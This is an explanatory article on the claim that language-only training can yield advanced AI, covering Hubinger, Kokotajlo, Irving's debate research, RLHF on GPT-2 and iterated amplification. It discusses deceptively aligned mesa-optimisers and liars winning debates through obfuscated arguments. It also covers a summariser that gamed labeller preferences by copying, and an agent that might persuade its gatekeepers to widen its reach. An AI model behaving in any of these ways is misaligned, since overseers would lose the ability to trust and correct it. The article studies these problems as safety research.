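# Language-only training as a route to advanced AI

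## The claim that language is enough, and the terms it uses

Language-only training is a proposed route to advanced artificial intelligence in which developers train a system on language, without robot bodies, simulated worlds or video games. Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, argued for it in a few short passages between December 2019 and May 2020. He claimed that language is rich enough training data to produce the first advanced AI system anyone needs, as long as that system's main use is to help people build the next one.

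The claim grew out of a worry about safety. Amplification and debate are two schemes for training powerful AI systems that people can trust, and both work through questions and answers in words. In amplification, a human answers questions with a model's help, and the model learns to imitate the assisted answers. Repeating this should make the model steadily stronger. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a human judges between them. If the most capable systems can only come from some other kind of training, teams that use either scheme will fall behind teams that use neither.

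### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. "House" is usually one token, while a rare word may take three or four. To train the model, developers run it over existing text, compare its probabilities with the token that follows, and adjust its parameters (internal numbers, often billions of them) to make that token slightly more likely to follow the same text.

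The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a single token it is

loss = −log₂ p(true next token, given the text so far)

and with logarithms to base 2 it comes out in bits. A model that gave the true token a probability of 0.25 pays 2 bits. A probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, certainty costs nothing, and a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs 10 bits.

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss on the passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens. Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have losses of 1, 2 and 3 bits, for a total of 6 bits, and the passage has a probability of 1/64. Lowering the loss on a text is therefore the same as raising the logarithm of the probability the model gives it.

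The lowest possible average loss is usually above zero. Suppose a phrase is followed by one of two words, equally often. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit every time. A model that gives one word 0.9 and the other 0.1 has a loss of 0.15 bits when the first appears and 3.32 bits when the second does, an average of 1.74. The even split is best here because average loss is always lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. We can therefore predict what a perfect language model would do without knowing how it works inside. It would continue text exactly as the source of its training text would. Hubinger's case for safety depends on this.

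Predicting text may teach a model more than grammar and style because much text records the results of thinking. Grammar is only partly useful for predicting the next line of a proof, the last move in the record of a chess game or the diagnosis at the end of a case report. To lower its loss further, a model may have to work out the proof, the position or the illness. This intuition gives a reason to take the claim seriously, but how much of this real models learn is an empirical question.

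A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text and has not been trained to be helpful, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training data. The best-known base model of late 2019 was OpenAI's GPT-2.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from rewards rather than from examples, as it does in language modelling. The model produces an output (a move in a game, an answer, a string of motor commands), some procedure scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody has to supply the right output, so the model can find ones that no human would have shown it. But *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) gives two reasons why RL may cost much more than language modelling. The data have to come from the current model's behaviour, so developers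 must keep collecting new data, and the model learns little from each data point. A complicated environment makes this worse, especially one that involves the real world.

*Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* quotes the deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun's comparison of intelligence to a cake, in which self-supervised learning (predicting some parts of the data from others) is the cake itself and RL is the cherry on top. The comparison favours prediction over reward, but it doesn't favour text over other kinds of data, since LeCun was talking about human and animal learning, and animals have no text to predict.

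### Kokotajlo's dilemma

Daniel Kokotajlo's *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (2019) prompted the exchange in which Hubinger first stated his claim. In "prosaic" alignment, safety researchers assume that today's methods may be enough to reach human-level AI without a new theory of intelligence. They modify those methods in the hope of building a system that is safe and almost as capable as the best unsafe one. Amplification and debate are both prosaic approaches.

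In his December 2019 post, Kokotajlo starts from the conjecture that the most capable AI will come from combining the best algorithms, training objectives, and data or environments, and that any method lacking one of these will do much worse. For example, he imagines that the best known way to general intelligence is to evolve a population of giant neural networks in a large and varied collection of video games. The resulting systems are as clever as dogs one year, as chimpanzees two years later, and as a person with an IQ of 80 two years after that. A safety researcher who watches this happen has two options.

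Plan 1 is to train a system from scratch inside the safety scheme. The researcher borrows the best algorithm but has the system learn by debating in front of human judges, and never trains it on the video games. If the conjecture is true, the system will be much weaker than its rivals and may not be able to debate hard topics at all.

Plan 2 is to train on the video games first and then retrain the finished system to debate. This keeps the capability, but the system may by then have aims of its own. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger distinguishes the loss that developers use in training from the objective that the model learns to follow internally. A trained model that itself searches for ways to reach some objective is a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one its developers had in mind. In the worst case the model is deceptively aligned, meaning that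 it behaves well during training because doing so serves some other aim. Retraining might then improve the model's behaviour without changing that aim.

Kokotajlo had earlier thought of mesa-optimisers as an accident that might happen to a safety scheme. He now concluded that competitive schemes "must deliberately create misaligned mesa-optimizers" and then find a way to fix them. This conclusion follows fairly closely from his conjecture, but he offered no evidence for the conjecture, only an illustration. The illustration is biased against text because its agents compete in games.

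Much also depends on the word "competitive", which Kokotajlo and Hubinger divide up differently. Kokotajlo separates cost from timing. A safe method could be ready as early as the unsafe one but cost far more, or it could cost about the same but arrive years later, and he worried more about lateness. Hubinger separates the training process from the system it produces. A method has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the resulting system can do what people want advanced AI for. A method can meet either condition without meeting the other.

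The comments under Kokotajlo's post describe a route between the two plans. Developers could train an agent and a question-answerer together, so that every update changes both and the question-answerer can draw on whatever the agent has learned. Commenters discussed whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, would have been nearly as good if it had had to learn to answer questions at the same time. In reply, one commenter asked whether a model only slightly larger than a StarCraft player could do both jobs, and whether training could find it in only slightly more time. The commenter thought the answer to both was probably yes, and called the matter empirical. If joint training works, amplification and debate do not need any assumption about language, because developers can combine them with whatever kind of training turns out to be strongest.

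Another commenter pointed out that plan 1 could fail even if the conjecture is false. A scheme that repeatedly needs human input during training may be too slow or too expensive, whatever data it uses. Amplification and debate both need such input, so proving that language is rich enough would not remove this problem.

### Hubinger's reply, in three wordings

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Hubinger agreed that the dilemma was a real concern for prosaic methods. He said that amplification and debate escape it by assuming that language modelling alone will supply everything they need at a competitive cost. He thought this assumption was probably true, but that people working on such schemes should state it more often.

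Hubinger does not dispute Kokotajlo's conjecture, but he denies that it has to be a problem for plan 1. If text is the best data and prediction the best objective, a team that trains from scratch on text has left nothing out. He argues that language is structured richly enough to supply "all the high-level cognition you could want", and that people will not care about the abilities it cannot supply, such as fine-grained control. He also suggests that if the first highly advanced system exists mainly to help build the second, language modelling "on some curriculum" (with some choice about which text the model sees and when) only has to be good enough for that.

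One commenter could see how an agent might take over building the next AI, but found it hard to picture what people would do with a very good text predictor. Hubinger replied that amplification and debate aim to produce an oracle, a system that answers arbitrary questions, including questions about how to build the next AI. People would then build it themselves using the oracle's answers.

Kokotajlo's rejoinder, made to a different commenter, John_Maxwell, was that his own conjecture applies to language models too. He argued that training on the whole internet will give better results than training on a corpus of debates, so a team that wants a strong debater must first train a general predictor of internet text and then retrain it, which is plan 2. Whether plan 2 is dangerous in this form depends on whether predicting text produces an agent with aims. Kokotajlo could think of ways in which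 it might. John_Maxwell pressed him on the gap between "might" and "must", and Kokotajlo edited his post to say that the dilemma does not really arise if text prediction reliably produces non-agents, though he doubted that it would. In a later comment he wrote that he had been too sceptical and that pretrained language models were, for the most part, probably not agents. That concession does not extend to models that developers go on to train with RL.

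Hubinger used the second wording in a post on amplification published on 10 January 2020. He saw a strong case for language "being sufficiently rich as a dataset for training an AGI" (artificial general intelligence), at least for the tasks people will want their first AGI to do. His example was again improving AI designs, and he acknowledged that language would probably not be enough if the first AGI needed fine motor control. In a footnote, he credited much of the thinking to Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate proposal. He later edited the post to say that "language" included embedded images, videos and the like.

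The wider definition had moved into the main text by 29 May 2020, the date of the third wording. In the overview paper, Hubinger writes that imitating human language, together with techniques for learning more from each example, will probably be competitive at highly cognitive tasks such as general-purpose decision-making. He doesn't expect it to be competitive at some other tasks, such as fine motor control. Imitative amplification, the version in which the model copies the assisted human's answers, should then be training-competitive as long as the main economic uses of AGI are cognitive.

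This is the most careful of the three, and it also changes the condition. The test in December and January was whether the system could help build its successor, whereas the May test, for this proposal, is whether the system can meet the main economic demand for AGI. A system could pass the first test and fail the second, for instance if it were a good research assistant but the largest demand was for household robots. Hubinger also treats the point as a matter of training competitiveness, though by his own definitions the question of which tasks people want done belongs to performance competitiveness.

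### The argument as premises

Put together, the three versions give an argument with five premises.

1. Language contains the structure of high-level cognition, so a good enough predictor of language will have learned to reason and make decisions.
2. People do not need their first advanced system to have the abilities that language lacks, such as fine motor control.
3. The main use of that first system is to help build the next one.
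4. Developers can make the imitation of language efficient enough that a team using it keeps its lead.
5. Amplification can make the resulting model stronger than the people it imitates.

The conclusion is that a team can get its first advanced AI system from language-only training and stay competitive.

The argument depends most on premise 1, which is also its least precise premise. In the thread, a commenter called Ofer asked how good a language model would have to be, and whether it would, for example, pass a demanding text-based Turing test. Nobody set a threshold. Someone else suggested that a sufficient model could translate freely between a map and a description in words, so that it could use "the red rose is in the corner" to find the rose on a plan of the room. That is a reasonable description of success, but it assumes that a model can get the map from the words, which is what premise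 1 has to establish.

Nearly all the support for the second premise comes from the third. People can ignore motor control if they want AI to design better AI, but not if they want it for surgery or warehouse work. The word "first" also matters because, under this argument, later systems will need bodies and senses, and the first system will help design them.

Premise 4 is easy to confuse with premise 1. Text might contain everything a model needs and still be inefficient to imitate, because plain imitation gives the choice between two synonyms as much importance as the decisive step of a proof. Hubinger responds in the January post that developers can select the most useful examples as training proceeds (active learning) or give important examples more weight in the loss. No choice of positive weights would change a model that already matches the source on every example, but weights do change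 how quickly an imperfect model improves on the parts that matter. Hubinger does not estimate the size of this effect.

Premise 5, which is meant to raise the model above the level of its human examples, could fail for a different reason. Hubinger notes that, in the limit, imitative amplification approaches a vast tree of humans who consult one another. If hard problems require flashes of insight that no such tree can reproduce, the system will fall short however well it has learned from text.

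### Four meanings of "language only"

Supporters and critics of the claim have often meant different things, because "language only" can describe a system's data, output or objective. Four readings matter, and few objections apply to all of them.

On the strictest reading, the training data are only text. The natural objection concerns grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to, which people acquire through perception and action. People know many things they seldom write down, such as how a knot feels just before it slips. If such knowledge is essential to high-level thought, premise 1 is false for text.

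Hubinger never defended this reading very hard. In the comment thread he called it "obviously fine" for language data to have images inside them, which makes the edit to his January post look like a clarification rather than a retreat. If the data can include embedded images and video, the objection about grounding loses much of its force. The part about action remains, because a recording shows what happened but not what would have happened if the viewer had intervened. Almost any recording can be embedded in a document, and as "language" is read to include more of them, premise 1 becomes more likely to be true but less specific to language.

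On a third reading, the system may learn from anything but can produce only text. The objection from motor control applies to this reading. How much this limits the system depends on what the text is connected to, because programs and commands to machines are also text. Since this reading doesn't restrict training, a model that writes code and receives a reward whenever the code runs correctly satisfies it.

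That same model does not meet the fourth reading, in which imitation is the only objective. Paul Christiano, a leading developer of the amplification approach, objected to this reading in the comments. He doubted that maximising the log probability of natural text or human demonstrations would be competitive, but said he had no strong view on whether a system could do without images as input and motor torques as output. His objection concerns the training objective, so adding video to the training data would not address it.

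Christiano also asked what would be so bad about using non-language data. Hubinger answered that an imitation objective has a real safety benefit, because one knows what a model with a perfect score would do. Adding pictures to the data preserves that benefit, but replacing imitation with a reward generally removes it, because it is hard to say in advance what the highest-scoring behaviour will be. Christiano thought imitation, the feature Hubinger most wanted to keep for safety, was too weak to compete.

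Hubinger's first statement has the same ambiguity. He said in December that amplification and debate are both bets on "language modeling alone". But debate, as he describes it in the overview paper, is fundamentally RL, in which a model plays a zero-sum game against a copy of itself. Approval-based amplification, in which the model learns to produce answers that the assisted human approves of, also uses RL. Debate and approval-based amplification can be language-only in their data and output, but only imitative amplification can also be language-only in its objective.

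Evidence has to be sorted in the same way. Suppose a model learns from text, then goes through heavy RL, and ends up doing first-rate AI research. That would support the case for text as data and as output, but it would not show that imitation suffices. If a model reached the same level purely by predicting text mixed with video, that would support imitation but leave open whether text alone would have been enough.

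## Geoffrey Irving's work on language as the medium of training and supervision

Hubinger credited much of his thinking about language to Geoffrey Irving but did not say which writings or conversations had influenced him. Irving partly answered this in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He recalled that in 2018, when he worked at OpenAI, he promised his colleague Dario Amodei a document called "Language is enough to get to AGI". He wrote it in early 2019, most of a year before Hubinger's first comment on the subject. He added that other people at OpenAI were thinking along the same lines.

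Irving thought that internet text contains many ways of reasoning, some good and some bad. In his picture, developers first train a model on all of it, then use RL to pick out and strengthen the good ones, and with that "you get all the way there". He and Hubinger both thought language was rich enough as data and as output. Hubinger's imitative amplification relied on imitation alone, but Irving's route did not, which put him closer to Christiano on that point.

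Irving traces the idea to Christiano's alignment schemes and to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. When Irving joined OpenAI in 2017, Christiano was already describing schemes in which language models break a problem down by reasoning in words. The worry was that explicit reasoning would be too slow, and that strong systems would work some other way. AlphaGo eased that worry because it was the strongest Go player in the world and combined learned intuitions about good moves with an explicit search through a tree of moves.

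He was recalling this seven years later, after RL on language models had produced the reasoning models he was describing, and people tend to remember their forecasts as sharper than they were. But his publications from the time support most of his account.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a problem in supervising AI systems. People can train a system by demonstrating a task they can do themselves or, for some tasks they can't do, such as a robot's backflip, by choosing the attempts that look best. Neither method works when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may have subtle flaws too, and so on. The paper's proposed solution is to have two systems debate the answer.

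Both agents see the question, and each states an answer (they may agree). They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, and the other loses, so developers can train them by self-play, in which a model improves by playing against copies of itself. After training, users can skip the exchange and take the opening answer.

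Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The agents don't discuss the beaches, the hotels or most other considerations, because each pursues the line of argument it expects to win with. If both are strong debaters, the outcome of that one line is evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue.

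The approach depends on the claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could be true in some settings and false in others.

Their theoretical case for optimism is an analogy with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory they need. Replace the human judge with a program H that answers yes or no and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Used alone on a question q, the program settles only what it can work out itself, written H(q). Now let a powerful model offer evidence x for H to check. The answer is yes if

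∃x H(q, x)

which means that there is some x that H accepts. Many puzzles are slow to solve but quick to check, so H can now settle more questions. Adding an opponent who replies with y gives

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

or, in words, there is some x that H accepts whatever y the opponent produces. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" and, as far as anyone knows, brings harder questions within reach. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

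The paper uses prime numbers to show how a weak judge manages this. Say Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some 100-digit number. The judge can't check that, but the rules require Alice to say how many fall in the lower half of the range, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After about 330 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

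The same example shows how much the theorem assumes. An honest Alice has to know the true counts, and no existing computer could find them for a range of that size. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They argue that a weak judge need not be what limits the debaters. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later removed part of the difficulty. The 2018 framework assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and that the system was deterministic. Under the 2023 protocols, honesty can win with a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many, and the system can behave randomly. Both papers still model the judge as a program that never makes a mistake.

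### A debate without words

Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that their eventual goal was natural-language debate, with two models arguing and a person judging. They said open-ended dialogue models were still far below human performance and hard to evaluate, so they ran a debate that used no language.

The experimenters used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few random pixels of the pen stroke. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. The two debaters could see the whole image. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. They could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. For each image, the experimenters tried all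 nine possible lies and counted the liar's best result.

Debate raised the judge's accuracy to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four. Much of this gain depended on making the liar commit to one false digit at the start. In a version where the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, the honest player won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

The result is clear, but the setting was very simple. The debaters were not trained. They searched for good moves with full access to the judge, simulating 10,000 continuations before each one, and the experimenters decided which debater would be honest. Debaters who can only reveal pixels can't flatter the judge, change the subject or use a word in two senses, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people can judge arguments in words. Irving and his coauthors had informally played a related game in which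 people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each debater could reveal a single pixel. The honest side usually won, but they left formal tests for later.

In 2018, they also anticipated part of Kokotajlo's dilemma by a year and a half. A model might become very capable through self-play in a simulated world that has little to do with human goals, and such a world could produce training data much faster than people can answer questions. Developers could train a second model to predict the judge's verdicts, so that most debates would need no human. Irving wanted language to be the medium of supervision, but he and his coauthors conceded that competing with pure simulation might still be hard.

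### Text for facts, people for values

In February 2019, at about the time he was writing the document for Amodei, Irving published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* with Amanda Askell. They start from the premise that human values are too complicated to write down as rules. People can often judge a particular case even when they can't state the rule, so developers can ask them many questions about which actions or outcomes are better, train a model on the answers, and then train an AI system to do well according to that model. If the system's actions are statements, judging which is better involves both facts and values. For example, "Rain falls from clouds" and "many people dislike rain" are both good things for it to say.

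Human answers are slow and expensive to collect, so Irving and Askell suggest adding static data such as books and the internet. Ideally, they write, developers could treat this text purely as information about the world, with no values in it. The system would learn patterns from the text and learn from human answers which patterns are good. This is close to the two-stage method Irving described in 2026, and it is the best evidence from the time that he held the view he remembers holding.

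People who write about the world also praise, blame and take sides, so their text contains more than neutral facts. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving says that training on text teaches a model how human traits correlate, including how one kind of bad behaviour goes with another. He cites an experiment by Owain Evans and others, who trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also began to admire dictators. It's hard to see why this would happen to a model that had learned only neutral facts from its text. Irving finds some hope in these correlations, because the effects of training on good behaviour also seem to spread.

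Debates in natural language were still well beyond AI systems, as they had been in 2018, so Irving and Askell proposed studying supervision with people in place of the models. Two human debaters would argue in front of a human judge, and a social science experiment could then test whether honest debaters win, without any machine learning. The debaters should know more than the judge, and the experimenters should know the true answer so that they can tell whether the judge got it right.

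Irving and Askell thought debate might magnify a judge's strengths and flaws. A good enough judge would follow arguments they could never have invented, but a biased one would reward debaters for appealing to the bias. Their informal trials had mixed results. In a debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson who had watched the whole debate misunderstood the question and decided that the liar was the honest debater. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so it went uncorrected. They fixed this in a second debate by letting a judge ask questions throughout.

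Beth Barnes, whom Irving hired to run such experiments at OpenAI, found a harder problem. Her debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She found and fixed several ways for liars to win, but there was one she could not fix. A liar would build a long, complicated argument containing an error that neither debater could find. The honest debater could only say that there must be a flaw, and the liar could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. Irving has kept working on the theory of debate, most recently in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), written with Jonah Brown-Cohen and others, but he says this problem still has no good solution. He expects it to affect amplification too, and any other scheme in which models help to supervise models beyond the level that people can reliably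 check.

### Rewards for text

Irving recalls that Christiano and Alec Radford tried RL from human feedback on language in the summer of 2017, and that it didn't work. It worked two years later in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), which Irving co-wrote with Christiano, Radford, Amodei and others. The team trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, either in a positive and happy way or with vivid description. The other two were to summarise news articles and Reddit posts.

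For each input, the model wrote four outputs and a human labeller picked the best. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices, then used RL to make GPT-2 produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. They did not let it chase the score freely. For an input x and output y, the quantity it learned to maximise was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives the output, and ρ is the probability that the original language model gave it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. For news summaries it was 0.1, so an output that had become eight times as likely as it was under the original model lost about 0.2 points of reward (the natural logarithm of 8 is 2.08).

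In the two style tasks, the labellers judged style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the writing coherent and on topic. They expected that without it, a model trained to maximise a positive-sentiment score would produce nonsense. The model had already learned how English works by predicting text, so the labellers only had to show which style to aim for.

Training the model to write in a particular style took only 5,000 human comparisons, after which labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for description. Using 20,000 comparisons brought no clear improvement. Training it to summarise took 60,000 labels and produced stranger results.

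| The trained model's summaries against | Preferred, Reddit posts | Preferred, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| the original model's | 96% | 91% |
| human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| the first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation model beat human writers 96% of the time but lost to the opening sentences of the post, so it had probably not mastered summarising. They found that it had learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news, though it was fairly good at skipping greetings and other preambles. Copying also kept most of its summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 for each task and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 6 of 30 on each task for the original model.

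The researchers had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, and a hurried labeller can spot copied sentences much faster than check whether a summary is true. The labels were also noisy. The researchers chose the same Reddit summary as the hired labellers 46% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and agreed among themselves only about 60% of the time. The first serious trial of Irving's method therefore succeeded as training, because rewards changed a language model's behaviour quickly and cheaply. It was much less reassuring as supervision, because the model learned what the labellers rewarded, which for summaries differed from what the researchers wanted.

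### Why study language agents first

By 2021 Irving was at DeepMind, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had shown how much next-token prediction could achieve. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), with Irving as last author, argued that safety researchers should turn their attention to language agents, systems that act only by producing natural-language text. Earlier researchers had mostly imagined an agent that acts in the physical world, such as a cleaning robot.

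They argued that language systems were improving quickly, and that prediction at scale was hard enough to produce a very general system that could pick up new tasks from a few examples. Companies can also release software faster than physical products, so they thought problems with language agents would probably arrive sooner.

Kenton and colleagues also thought such agents were arguably safer to begin with, because an agent that can only send text to a person has less power over its surroundings than one with motors, and a more restricted agent should be easier to control. But they noted that somebody could connect the text output to machinery, and that a clever enough agent might persuade its human gatekeepers to do so.

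Their last reason is the one most closely related to debate. People should find an explanation in ordinary language easier to follow than one they have to infer from a robot's movements, and following a system's reasons helps them decide whether to trust it. But being able to write doesn't make a language agent explain itself truthfully. Developers still have to reward it for true explanations, which again raises the question of who can judge whether an explanation is true.

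Kenton and colleagues were setting research priorities, not claiming that language is sufficient for AGI. Their definition restricts only a system's output, so it covers base models such as GPT-3 as well as agents that learn text-based games by RL.

### Irving's views in 2026

Irving later became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and now holds the same post at Resolution, a research organisation he co-founded to work on aligning superintelligence. He still believes in training on text followed by RL, but says he was wrong to expect it to work sooner than it did. The turning point was o1, the 2024 OpenAI model that began the current line of models trained to reason at length before answering. He guesses that the delay came partly from tuning the RL and partly from base models that could not yet correct their own errors well enough to reason for long without going astray.

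Irving thinks RL helps because it addresses a weakness of text as training data. People often write down a conclusion without the reasoning that led to it, so a model that has to predict the conclusion must either do the missing work internally or make something up. RL lets the model write out the work and rewards it when it succeeds, and it also weeds out ways of reasoning that don't work. Irving sees a related gap in the data for practical tasks, which is plentiful but consists mostly of static records of what somebody did, whereas RL needs an environment in which the model can try things for itself. He expects models to become good at turning these records into environments.

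This is a large part of why he thinks superintelligence could arrive within two or three years. His main uncertainty is whether models will become good not only at tasks like coding and proof but also at tasks with no clean test of success, such as fuzzy planning. He thinks they will lag on these by less than most people assume, with progress coming from steady data collection rather than a sudden leap. He allows that superintelligence could take ten years, and hopes it does. He would like to see separate progress curves for the two kinds of task but doesn't know where to find them, so this part of his forecast rests largely on judgement.

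Irving is much less confident about supervision. He says AI companies plan to train models to have good character, use them to help supervise their successors, and monitor them closely. He thinks this could work but sees no strong argument that it will. Models can now debate in words, which they could not do in 2018, but he says their accuracy decays after a couple of turns, whereas people can argue for hours. Experiments on today's models therefore may not show what would happen with much stronger debaters.

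Irving uses Go to illustrate the danger of training a model to satisfy a judge weaker than itself. A Go program trained only against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. A model trained with a weaker judge could go wrong in the same way, as the 2019 summaries did to a mild degree.

Irving has also come to doubt that written reasoning reveals as much as supervisors would like. He says that when asked a question, he often guesses the answer by instinct and then produces reasons as he talks, and he thinks models do much the same. A supervisor who reads a model's reasoning may sometimes be reading a justification the model wrote after settling on the answer. He thinks this is part of how intelligence works, in people as well as machines, and that alignment methods must cope with it.

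## How amplification would turn a language model into a stronger question-answerer

A model that copies human answers perfectly is no better than the people it copies, so it is too weak for research that people find hard. Imitative amplification is meant to raise the model above that level by training it to copy the answers people give when they have the model's help.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the general method, called iterated amplification. It is meant for tasks that no single person can do or even judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. Developers could train a model on people's judgements of such designs, but the model would inherit any errors in those judgements. They could instead train it on how real transport systems turned out, but each new data point would take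 ten years to collect.

### One round of training

Take the transport question as Q, and call the human H and the model M. A round of training has four steps.

1. H splits Q into easier questions, such as which design serves more people, what each would cost and how each might fail.
2. M answers the sub-questions. H can wait for one answer before choosing the next sub-question.
3. H reads the sub-answers and writes an answer to Q.
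4. Developers adjust M so that, when it sees only Q, it is more likely to produce H's answer.

Step 3 involves human values, because H has to decide how much extra cost a shorter journey is worth. M has to learn that trade-off from the many answers that depend on it.

Hubinger writes Amp(M) for the first three steps, the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to M. The loss for imitative amplification is then

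L(M) = E_Q [ d( M(Q), Amp(M)(Q) ) ]

where E_Q is an average over the training questions and d is a distance between two answers. It isn't obvious how to measure the distance between two pieces of text, but a language model provides a way. As Hubinger explains in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, the model assigns a probability to any sentence, including the one the human wrote. If the human's answer is A, the distance can be −log₂ p(A | Q), which is the ordinary language-modelling loss on A.

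At the start M's sub-answers are useless, so H ignores them and M learns to answer the questions that H can answer unaided. H can then pass those questions to M and use its answers to tackle slightly harder ones, which M learns to answer next. Christiano and his coauthors compare this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, in which a search through possible moves plays better than the network alone and the network learns to imitate the search. AlphaZero could always check its play against the rules of the game, which determine who won, whereas the only standard in amplification is how H splits questions and combines answers.

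M appears on both sides of the loss, so it could lower the loss without improving its answers, by giving H sub-answers so simple that H's final answer became easy to predict. Hubinger's follow-up post of February 2020, *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, uses a separate copy of M as the target, which developers regularly update to match M. Each training step then changes M's answer but not H's. A model that optimized for later rounds might still make H more predictable, so Hubinger wants developers to check that M isn't doing this.

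To save human time, the version that Christiano and colleagues built trains a second model to predict H's decisions and take H's place in most rounds. This second model should need far less data than M, because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers. Hubinger suggests that M could also take H's place in some rounds, perhaps those where it is most confident.

### Why progress in language models carries over

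The questions, sub-answers and final answers are all text, and the loss is the one developers already use to train language models, so only the source of the text is new. Hubinger concludes that imitative amplification can benefit from general progress in machine learning. If someone finds a better architecture or a more efficient way to train on text, M will copy Amp(M) more accurately without a redesign of the scheme. In the podcast, he points to GPT-2 and GPT-3 as reasons for optimism because they learned to do something very similar.

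This is a good argument about step 4. It's weaker for the other steps, because H won't know how to break up a hard question just because the text predictor is better, and H's time costs the same as before. Hubinger lists collecting human data among the things that could go wrong.

### What the process converges to

Suppose that training works perfectly, so that each round produces a model that answers exactly as the assisted human did. Call the starting model M₀. Then

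M₁ = Amp(M₀), M₂ = Amp(M₁), M₃ = Amp(M₂), …

M₁ answers as a human would with M₀'s help. M₂ answers as a human would with M₁'s help, which amounts to a human consulting humans who consult M₀. After n rounds there are n layers of imaginary humans with M₀ underneath. Training has nothing left to change once

M = Amp(M)

and a model that satisfies this equation is a fixed point of Amp. Christiano calls it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He pictures a person with a question-answering machine, where the machine perfectly imitates how that same person would answer if they had the machine. The person can therefore consult a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on.

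The equation alone doesn't guarantee a useful result. If H passed every question to M unchanged and repeated the reply, every possible M would satisfy the equation. The humans have to make their sub-questions easier, so that each branch of the tree ends, after finitely many steps, with someone who answers without help. The answers then depend only on the humans, not on M₀.

According to Hubinger, reaching HCH exactly also requires infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, because M has to predict the assisted human perfectly on every possible input. With finite data, two models can agree on all the training questions, and so have the same training loss, but disagree on everything else. Even a very large training set can leave out questions that M needs to learn from. Christiano and colleagues point out that the set must cover sub-questions as well as the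 questions people care about, since a question about buses soon leads to one about interest rates.

Each round splits the question only once, and M learns only from the question and the final answer. A trained M would therefore not contain a tree of people, or necessarily work like one, and it may use shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Hubinger thinks M must compress the tree in some such way for the method to be competitive, because the tree itself is far too large to run.

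### Errors in a tree of 121 people

Suppose each person who gets a question splits it into three, and that this happens four times before anyone answers unaided. The resulting tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 people. If each spends 15 minutes, even this small tree takes about 30 hours of human thought to produce one answer. M would have to learn to produce that answer directly.

Much larger trees may be necessary. Christiano once guessed that a tree with ten levels, in which each person works for a day and asks ten sub-questions, might be enough to get from knowing no calculus to general relativity. That comes to more than a billion days of work, or about three million years. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

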